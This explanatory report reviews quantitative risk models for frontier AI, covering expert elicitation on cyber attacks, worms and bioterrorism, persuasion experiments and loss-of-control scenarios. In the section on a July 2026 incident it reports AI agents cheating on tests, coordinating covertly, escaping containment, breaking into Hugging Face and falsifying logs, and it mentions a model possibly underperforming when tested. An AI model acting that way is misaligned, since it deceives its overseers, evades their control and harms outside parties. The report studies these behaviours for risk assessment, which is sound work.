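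A capability test alone is at Level 0. So is a scenario map without probabilities or damage figures, such as Chin's flowcharts. The method of Wisakanto and colleagues is roughly a coarse Level 3, since it gives each risk a likelihood and a severity but no full curve.

The SaferAI method is harder to place because it produces a full distribution, as in Level 4, but one that covers only the experts' uncertainty about average annual damage. It leaves out variation from year to year, so it can't distinguish frequent small losses from rare huge ones. If average annual damage of €60 million comes from three attacks a year that cost €20 million each, the chance of losing more than €1 billion in a given year is close to zero. If it comes from a rare attack that costs €2 billion, that chance is 3%.

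Murray and colleagues say the method supports claims such as "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", but strictly speaking it supports claims about how confident the experts are that average damage exceeds a given amount. This makes it a Level 3 estimate with a careful account of its uncertainty. They acknowledge that the method probably understates total risk when rare, extreme losses make up much of the damage, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

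The method could reach Level 5 with a second loop in the simulation, an extension that Murray and colleagues mention but don't use. The outer loop would draw one expert's estimates of the averages, and the inner loop would use them to simulate many individual years. Each pass of the outer loop would produce one curve, and the distance between the curves would show how much the experts disagree. The analyst would also need to know how much damage varies from one attack to another, which the experts in the cyber study didn't have to estimate.

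## What have published models of cyber and biological attacks found?

Most published models of cyber attacks suggest that AI raises the expected damage, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. In biology, the best-known estimate is that a sufficiently capable AI system could make a deliberate epidemic about seven times as likely, but the largest laboratory trial so far found no clear benefit from mid-2025 AI models.

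### From hacking exercises to malware

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of a single step in an attack. In the scenario, a criminal group has tricked someone at a large company with a phishing email and now has to create and install malicious software. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The team asked cybersecurity experts how far this would rise if the group could use an AI model able to solve a given exercise from the Cybench benchmark. The five exercises chosen had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

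The experts' answers imply a chance of 30–35% with the best models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. These figures come from a two-hour online workshop in which only seven experts answered all the questions. The team then removed answers from two who had misunderstood the task.

The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. For the second-hardest exercise, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other group both gave 33%. The group with the higher estimates reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other group thought that real attacks are much messier than exercises and that using AI well is itself a rare skill.

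The five answers average 48%, but none of the experts gave that figure. If nothing else about the attack changed, the expected damage would more than double under the higher group's answers and rise by about a third under the lower group's. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more exercises of this kind wouldn't help, because the experts disagreed about what success in an exercise means for a real attack. Uplift studies would give the experts more direct evidence.

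### Nine kinds of cyber attack

Murray and colleagues modelled nine complete attacks in their larger cyber study, published in December 2025. The human experts covered only ransomware against small companies, while language models covered all nine attacks. The table shows how expected annual damage changes when attackers have full access to the best AI of October 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

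| Attack | Attackers' level (1 = amateurs, 5 = leading states) | Expected damage with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Theft of passwords for resale | 2 | Higher |
| Denial of service (flooding a system with traffic) | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Lower |
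| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage against state targets | 5 | Lower |

The estimates rise well above the 2025 level for a hypothetical AI model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The team found no clear sign that AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. It found little evidence that AI lets ransomware attackers move on to bigger targets, but some evidence of this for attacks on infrastructure, where the number of attackers rose more for large facilities than for small ones.

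The two falls are surprising and probably at least partly an artefact of the method. The language models' explanation was that 2025 AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

Take the earlier example of a quantity with a most likely value of 3 and limits of 1 and 11, which has an average of 4. If an estimator keeps the 3 but narrows the limits to 1 and 5, the average becomes

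(1 + 4 × 3 + 5) ÷ 6 = 3.

The average has fallen by a quarter even though the estimator never claimed that AI makes any difference. If all four factors in the formula fell by a quarter, expected damage would fall by 68%.

### Language models in place of experts

The team used a language model instead of human experts to save time and money. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, using human experts costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks for a single scenario. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

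For the scenario that both panels estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often much lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so if one panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage per attack are each half of the other's, its expected damage is an eighth as high. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

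Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. If the experts were right, the other eight scenarios may understate the risk, but the experts made some odd estimates. One gave a value one-third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

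The language model sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions stated that such a model could also solve all the easier tasks. Its five personas gave more similar estimates than the experts did, possibly because they were all the same model. If so, their agreement is a poor guide to how certain the answer is. A second round of estimates, which often helps human panels, made little difference.

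Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in effect estimating how useful a model like itself would be to criminals, because its own Cybench score represented the best AI at the time. There is no evidence that this biased its answers. But if a signatory used its own model to estimate the risk of launching that model, the AI Office would have good reason to ask for a second opinion.

The human panel's estimates are also extremely uncertain. The average result for total risk is higher than three quarters of the results, so a small number of very bad outcomes account for much of the expected damage. The experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, but the language model's estimates showed no such pattern. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider the comparisons between scenarios more useful.

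### Where the increase comes from

The team compared the factors on a logarithmic scale to find out how much each contributed. In the first example, with ten criminal groups, AI multiplied the number of attempts by 1.5 and the success rate by 2, so expected damage tripled. On this scale, the attempts account for 37% of the increase and the success rate for 63%. These shares add up to 100%, whereas the separate effects of €10 million and €20 million left €10 million of the increase unexplained.

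No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the language model predicted that attackers who struck more often would run into practical limits and attract more police attention.

In the scenario with human experts, most of the improvement in attackers' success rate with 2025 AI came from privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains more control over a system. Moving from one machine to another contributed little, but it contributed more at higher levels of AI capability. Without AI, attackers failed more often at privilege escalation than at moving between machines, but with 2025 AI they failed more often at moving between machines. A company that chose its defences using only the baseline without AI might therefore strengthen the wrong step.

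Murray and colleagues took their initial list of attack types from an analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) of incidents recorded by Google's security teams. Rodriguez and colleagues also look for the steps in an attack that are expensive for attackers and that AI could make cheaper. If an attack costs €100,000, of which €80,000 goes on one step, an AI model that halves the cost of that step saves the attacker €40,000, while one that makes a €5,000 step free saves only €5,000. This approach can show why an attack that is already possible might become much more common, but it doesn't show how much damage would follow, so an estimate of expected damage is still needed.

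In the nine models, companies' defences stay the same while attackers adopt AI, because the team thinks attackers are likely to adopt it faster. Even so, the results are better read as estimates of the uplift to attackers before defenders react than as forecasts of damage.

### Computer worms

SaferAI's scenarios are mostly common types of attack. Developers' safety policies usually focus on single disasters, but GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that the Code's cyber risk could also cover AI-enabled growth in many smaller attacks. If so, a signatory would need to model both kinds of damage, because each requires different data.

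In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the research organisation GovAI modelled a rare but very damaging type of attack. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself, and they studied worms that destroy or lock data. They estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, and that a worse version of either could have caused around $100 billion.

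The hardest part of building such a worm is developing what they call an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software without any action by the victim. The 2017 attacks are good evidence for this, because both used exploits developed by the US National Security Agency and came within two months of a leak that made them public. Once attackers had the exploits, they evidently had little trouble with the rest.

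The researchers asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters how much the risk would rise if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. They assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. The answers therefore don't account for how likely such a model is to appear, or for the chance that its developer restricts access.

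The researchers estimated the risk in two ways. A model based on attackers' abilities, willingness to attack and the likely damage gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, counting only the first major worm. When they asked directly about all worms in 2026, the median estimate of annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The estimated chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled.

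Respondents largely agreed on the order of magnitude, but not on how willing states would be to attack or how capable mid-level hackers are. They expected either safeguards or a four-month head start for defenders to reduce the risk, but disagreed about how much. Only 17 to 21 people took part in each round, and they had read an earlier version of the researchers' analysis, which may have brought their answers closer together.

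### When AI models outgrow the benchmarks

The survey's forecasts soon looked out of date. The median expert expected AI to reach the "elite exploit" threshold in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos was already much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti don't think it met their threshold, because the public couldn't use a version without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an unrestricted model of the same strength would, and they call both forecasts conservative.

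This affects when the danger might arrive, but it doesn't invalidate the estimate of what happens if AI reaches the threshold. That estimate may still be reasonable if AI gets there earlier than expected, although attackers and defenders may have changed by then.

A more serious problem is that benchmark-based estimates stop rising once models solve every task. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by October 2025. In the malware pilot, a model that barely solved the last exercise and one that could run a whole attack alone would get the same estimate of 40–65%. For the stronger model, that range is at best a lower limit on what the experts would have estimated if they had known what it could do.

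A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that benchmark scores are weak evidence of Mythos's potential impact. The commenter suggested giving experts a detailed description of the model and asking them directly how much damage to expect in a year. Experts could then consider effects that the formula leaves out, such as a surge in attacks once crime becomes more profitable, or a sharp increase in spending on defence.

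SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that separate estimates for each step show where the risk comes from and where experts disagree. The commenter answered that experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about how the steps combine, and that the organisers' formula would hide that disagreement. Halstead and Righetti ask experts to estimate both the steps and the total. This is a good compromise, because a large gap between the experts' total and the one calculated from the steps would show that the formula had probably missed something.

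SaferAI accepts that relying on only two benchmarks is probably its method's main limitation. It is adding evidence such as tests in realistic computer networks and records of real incidents. A developer with a model beyond the top of the scale would need new tests and new expert estimates, and eight weeks per scenario is a long time if the launch date is already set. The developer could instead define a threshold by what people achieve with the model, as Halstead and Righetti did. Such a threshold remains useful after models solve a benchmark, but checking whether a model has reached it requires an expensive study.

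### A model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used the same conditional approach for biology. He considered only individuals or very small groups who make a virus in order to start an epidemic, so his figures exclude attacks by states and many other kinds of biological attack. His AI scenario has two conditions:

- A trial finds that AI increases the share of science and technology graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points.
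- AI helps such graduates produce attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory.

For each of three groups of people, the model multiplies

number of people × share able to make the virus × share who get past the other obstacles × share who try in a given year × chance that an attack starts an epidemic.

Multiplying Righetti's central values for each group shows where the risk comes from.

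| Group | People | Able to make the virus, without AI → with AI | Annual chance of an epidemic, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| Science and technology graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03% → 0.69% |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01% → 0.21% |
| Total | | | 0.16% → 1.14% |

The totals are close to those from his Monte Carlo simulation, which gives 0.15% without AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 12.75%). His tables label the third factor as the share of people who would be caught, but he treats it as a success rate when discussing the survey. The calculation produces these totals only if the factor is a success rate.

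Most of the risk comes from the small group of specialists without AI, but from the far more numerous graduates with it. The rise in graduates' laboratory success rate, which the trial would measure, accounts for only about a third of the total increase in risk. If only this rate changed, the annual risk would be 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups, and that graduates and other people would be twice as likely to try if AI improved their chances. Without this doubling, the annual risk would be 0.69%.

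The doubling is plausible, but no test of an AI model can measure it, so two analysts could accept the same trial result and still disagree widely about the risk.

Righetti's simulation gives a median of 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it (90% range 1,200 to 305,000). He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, the level of damage that OpenAI's safety policy defines as severe harm. The average is higher than the median because a few simulated results are extremely bad. If the results follow a lognormal curve, a common shape when uncertain factors multiply, the average is about four times the median. A regulator comparing the cost of safeguards with the lives they save would normally need the average.

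In a further scenario, AI also helps to discover new viruses. Expected deaths rise to about 50,000 a year, mainly because Righetti raises the assumed death toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3%.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and of expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their apparently strong agreement may partly reflect that reasoning, and for some inputs one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's.

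*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a larger group who hadn't seen Righetti's estimates. Righetti reports that their answers roughly matched his scenario that includes virus discovery. This is better evidence that his figures are typical of informed opinion, although that opinion could still be wrong about an event with so few precedents.

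### What a laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to Righetti's laboratory success rate. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the rest access to the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

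Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need around 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

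In a risk simulation, it is better to represent this result as a probability distribution over the whole plausible range of uplift, and to add other evidence that might narrow that range, than to use a single value. Setting the uplift to exactly 1, on the reading that AI has no effect, would discard all the uncertainty. Using 0.79 would be worse, because AI would then lower the modelled risk.

The trial provides some of that evidence. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Their estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32. A modeller who applied 1.42 to each of the three tasks separately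 would get a combined multiplier of 2.86, more than twice that estimate.

Modellers also have to judge how to transfer the trial's result to another model. Righetti assumes that 1% of graduates can make the virus without AI. If a modeller multiplies this by the trial's limits of 0.24 and 2.62, and changes nothing else, the annual risk of an epidemic lies between 0.14% and 0.21%. The result can also be expressed as a difference, which a standard calculation puts between about 10 percentage points lower with AI and 7 points higher. Adding 7 points to Righetti's 1% gives an annual risk of 0.38%. The upper estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the modeller uses a ratio or a difference, and the trial can't be used to choose between them because its participants and tasks weren't the same as those in Righetti's model.

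On either calculation, the trial is evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not reached his 10-point threshold, though it doesn't rule out a smaller increase that would still matter.

People with AI also got further, though they didn't finish more often. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. AI may have brought less skilled people to the later steps, where they failed. A risk model that treats the steps as independent would have carried the early gains through to the end and overstated the uplift. But only nine people finished, so chance could also explain the pattern.

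The participants often struggled to get accurate answers from the AI models, which gave good step-by-step instructions for some tasks but frequently made mistakes in others. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people may become better at using them. A signatory that launches a much stronger model can therefore use the trial as a starting point, but not as proof that its model adds little risk.

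### Newer work on biological risk

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies SaferAI's six steps to biological attacks and concludes that the uplift is "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". AI already provides a lot of information and substantial but still growing help with design. Its effect on carrying out a whole attack appears low and uncertain, which is consistent with the gap that Hong and colleagues found between test scores and laboratory work. Because the uplift varies by stage, a single multiplier for the whole attack would hide the stages where AI matters most.

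The uplift in Anthropic's trials with experts didn't rise with each new model either, and it dipped for Claude Opus 4.6. The dip may be real, or the model may have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) divides a biological attack into research, procurement, building and deployment, and uses simulation to produce a score that should resemble the expected casualties per incident. This score helps compare how much different AI models might help an attacker who has already decided to act. It leaves out how many people decide to act, a number that has a large effect on the result in Righetti's model. Kim and Potluri also propose a cumulative score for total expected casualties, which would be closer to what a regulator needs.

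The AI developer Reflection ran a smaller trial before releasing its model Beam. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 participants had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or the rival model Kimi K3. None did any laboratory work. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and one unusual result strongly influenced the averages.

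Comparing Beam with a rival model is a sensible way to estimate its marginal risk, but Reflection also concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The comparison can't show this by itself, because both models might help equally, and with 20 participants even a large difference could go unnoticed. Reflection treats the trial as only one part of its assessment and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

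## Can loss of control and large-scale manipulation be modelled?

For cyber and biological attacks, analysts can estimate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the success rate and the damage per successful attack. This doesn't work well for loss of control or harmful manipulation, the other two risks that every signatory of the Code has to analyse. Researchers have measured some early steps towards these harms, such as how often AI agents try to get round their restrictions and how far a conversation with an AI model changes someone's opinion. Nobody has measured how those steps lead to large-scale harm.

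Few people have tried to model loss of control or large-scale manipulation from start to finish. Jan and Charbel say that nobody has rigorously modelled large-scale political manipulation or the escape of AI systems from inside the company that built them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda after a workshop with 22 experts, but it covers only parts of loss of control and leaves out manipulation.

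### Why loss of control doesn't fit the formula

Risk models of misuse start from a baseline without AI, but loss of control has no such baseline because it can't occur without AI. A developer also can't argue, as it can for misuse, that its AI model adds little risk when rival models carry the same risk, because an escape by one model doesn't replace an escape by another.

The first step in misuse is a person's decision to cause harm, and crime records give some idea of how often that happens. Loss of control can instead begin with the model's own tendencies, which depend on its training, its instructions and the task. The Code requires signatories to define their risk tiers by capabilities and lets them add tendencies, which it calls "propensities". Two equally capable models could therefore fall into the same tier even if one tries to get round its restrictions a hundred times as often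 as the other. Tendencies are harder to test than skills, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Some failures may also reinforce themselves. If training rewards a model for breaking a rule, the model may break rules more often, which brings more rewards. Jackson and colleagues point out that a standard Bayesian network can't represent this feedback, because its arrows can't form a loop.

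### What the existing models contain

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for the most extreme scenario, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it can overpower humanity. The catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

- such self-improvement is possible;
- someone builds an AI system that can start it;
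- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the system safe goals fail;
- the system doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The tree specifies these steps in detail, but Barrett and Baum measured none of them and assigned no probabilities. They were also unsure how some of the steps combine, so they marked two of the gates "AND/OR?". The type of gate can greatly change the estimated probability. Suppose developers take one safety measure before the self-improvement starts and another while it is under way, and each has an independent 50% chance of failing. The probability that the goals become unsafe is 25% if both measures must fail (AND) and 75% if one failure is enough (OR). Better data on how often each measure fails wouldn't show which gate is right.

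Barrett and Baum also assume, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is a catastrophe only if the system then causes great harm. Loss of control as the Code defines it starts much earlier and doesn't require superintelligence.

More recent work looks at less extreme scenarios. Jan and Charbel mention a threat model in which rogue AI agents replicate themselves. This scenario is associated with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents start a "rogue deployment", running inside an AI company without its permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a questionnaire. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small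 rogue deployments.

The evidence on motive comes partly from tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks, and one explanation is that training rewards them for convincing people that they have solved a problem. The tests measured this cheating, but it is an assumption that an agent that cheats on a test would also take over computing power to get its work done. This assumption has become more plausible since July 2026.

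Developers have also given estimates, but in words. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models at "very low but not negligible". The Code allows such an estimate, although it is as hard to check or compare as "moderate".

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

Some of the steps in these scenarios happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release. It had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do and tried to cut them off from the internet. OpenAI described the events in a technical report in August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour.

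Many of the agents had a task that was probably impossible. They kept trying, and some looked for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, they found a way to exchange messages and share what they had learned. On 8 July agents reached the internet. They then found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. On 20 July OpenAI connected the attack to its agents and stopped the tests.

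| Step in earlier scenarios | Did it happen? | What the incident helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue a goal their developer didn't intend | Yes, they tried to cheat the test | How often this happens, by task and setup |
| Containment fails | Yes, in May and again in July | How well the barriers hold |
| Agents work together against the rules | Yes | How many join once they are in contact |
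| The developer fails to notice or to act | Yes, for several weeks | How long detection takes |
| Agents keep going after the developer tries to stop them | No | Very little |
| An AI system improves itself into a superintelligence | No | Nothing |
| Agents cause a catastrophe | No | Nothing |

OpenAI reports no case in which agents copied the AI model itself to outside computers, so the central step of a replication scenario didn't happen either. But some of what the agents left behind was still usable after they stopped running. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found such material and used it to regain control of an internal service. A modeller who assumes that the danger ends when an agent stops would miss this.

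The incident is most informative about the first step. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. A developer could use such figures to predict which tests need the closest supervision.

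The setup mattered at least as much. In an evaluation that OpenAI created afterwards, the models' tendency to attack systems they were supposed to leave alone could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. This result is preliminary, and OpenAI was evaluating its own product. If it holds, a single "propensity" score for a model means little without a description of the setup.

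A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough when a developer runs many agents. Suppose that 1% of runs lead to an attempted break-in. In 10,000 runs, the developer should expect 100 attempts. If the rate falls to 0.01%, it should expect one, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 63%.

This assumes that the runs are independent, but at OpenAI they weren't. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. That 58% is not a reliable estimate of how often agents join an attack once they are in contact with others, because the agents on the board were mostly those with impossible tasks. They also influenced one another, so for a risk model the 700 agents are closer to one observation than to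 700. When METR sampled 30 of these agents, nine had received work that came, directly or indirectly, from a single coordinating agent.

The two accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Keeping the solutions out of reach might have prevented the attack if OpenAI is right, but probably wouldn't have if METR is. METR's work has its own limits, because OpenAI set the dates it could examine and METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long records.

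The incident provides little evidence of how severe the damage might have been if the agents had had a destructive goal or a longer head start. They took private code and some internal data, but a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### From one conversation to an election

Manipulation has the opposite difficulty. Researchers can study its first step with thousands of volunteers, but the harm is spread thinly across a population and has many other causes.

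*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each human group moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further AI moved them.

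| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did, so its advantage isn't limited to survey answers.

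An analyst can't apply these results directly to an election. The participants were paid to have the conversation, whereas voters can ignore a message. The researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, but people may vote weeks after seeing a message. And a shift in someone's view of a policy doesn't necessarily change their vote.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the missing steps. Ten million people vote in an election, and 500,000 of them have a full conversation with an AI model that supports one of two candidates. Of these, 10% decide to switch to that candidate, and 30% of those who switch still feel the same way on election day:

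500,000 × 10% × 30% = 15,000 votes.

Each switched vote changes the margin by two votes, so the total change is 30,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. That would decide only a very close election. If the AI model reached five million voters, the margin would change by 3 points. If the other side used an equally good model on as many people, the two efforts might cancel out.

The experiments inform only the 10%, and only indirectly. They suggest that AI moves opinions about one and a half times as far per conversation as an elite debater. AI could increase the number of conversations by much more. Half a million 14-minute conversations would take people about 117,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 65 full-time staff, while an AI model can hold many conversations at once. As with cyber attacks, an analyst who measured only the success rate could miss most of the uplift.

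Even a good estimate of the votes wouldn't establish how much harm was done. Cyber risk models measure harm in euros and biological ones in deaths, but there is no agreed unit for a distorted election. Persuasion also isn't always harmful. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI models to persuade by providing information, as an honest campaigner does, whereas the risk in the Code is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour. A signatory would therefore also need to test how readily its model deceives people when asked to.

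Researchers also partly disagree about how AI persuades people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including some with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, and reports that AI persuades mainly through facts and evidence. Results differ on whether messages tailored to a person's psychology work much better than general ones. A risk model built around personal data might therefore focus on the wrong safeguard.

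A signatory could still model part of this risk. It could report how many votes might change under several assumptions about reach, without putting a monetary value on them, since the Code accepts any adequate format. It could also model attempts to manipulate a few powerful people, which the Code's definition includes. This pathway has fewer steps because it doesn't depend on reaching millions of voters. It also overlaps with loss of control, because an AI system that can out-argue experts might persuade the people supposed to supervise it.

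### Precursors or precaution

People who think these risks can be modelled point to precursors, the measurable events that come before a disaster. Barrett and Baum suggested using their tree to decide which precursors to monitor. Jan and Charbel accept that risk models work best where failure data exist, but they expect AI to keep improving gradually, which would let developers measure important abilities before they become catastrophic.

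The Hugging Face incident partly supports them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour had appeared more than two months earlier. On 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. When OpenAI later reviewed the training records, it also found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during training, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. A developer could track how often this happens during training and use the rate in a risk model.

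But a precursor helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. After an alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this claim with hindsight. According to one of the Code's recitals, information about what led up to a serious incident is often dispersed and may be lost, so signatories should record it before an incident occurs.

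The case for precaution is that precursors provide little evidence about the last steps, which nobody has observed. Suppose developers contain ten out of ten incidents like this one. If the chance of failing to contain an incident were the same and independent each time, it could still be as high as 26%, because developers would then contain all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). More capable models might also hide the precursors. At OpenAI, some agents tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

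The Code's seventh recital supports precaution, "particularly" for risks where scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment. It asks little of signatories, who recognise that they should consider where current trends in adoption and research are heading when they identify risks. The recital doesn't require them to stop at any particular point or exempt them from modelling and estimating the risk.

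For loss of control, the two approaches work well together. A developer can estimate how often agents break out of their restrictions and how quickly staff notice, and can decide in advance which events will make it stop, all without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Under a rule of this kind that OpenAI has adopted, its teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

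Precaution is harder to apply to manipulation. Models are persuasive largely because they can quickly supply a lot of relevant information, which is also much of what makes them useful, and there is no obvious event that should trigger a stop. Developers would probably do better to measure how people use their models for political persuasion and how many voters they reach, because the experiments can't measure either.

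## What do developers do in practice?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks that mention some form of risk modelling. But to decide whether a model is safe enough to launch, they mostly rely on expert judgement and on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic has probably come closest to publishing a risk model. Its August 2026 risk report maps eight paths by which an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe, but it rates the steps in words rather than numbers.

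### What the public documents contain

The table compares the five developers' public documents with four things the Code asks for. Most of the entries come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence collected until 3 June 2026. The OpenAI entries come from the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and similar laws.

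| Developer | Risk scenarios | Modelled pathway | Probability and severity | Decision to accept the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Eight paths for one risk, less detail for others | Mapped for that risk | Ratings in words, such as "low" | Reasons in its risk reports |
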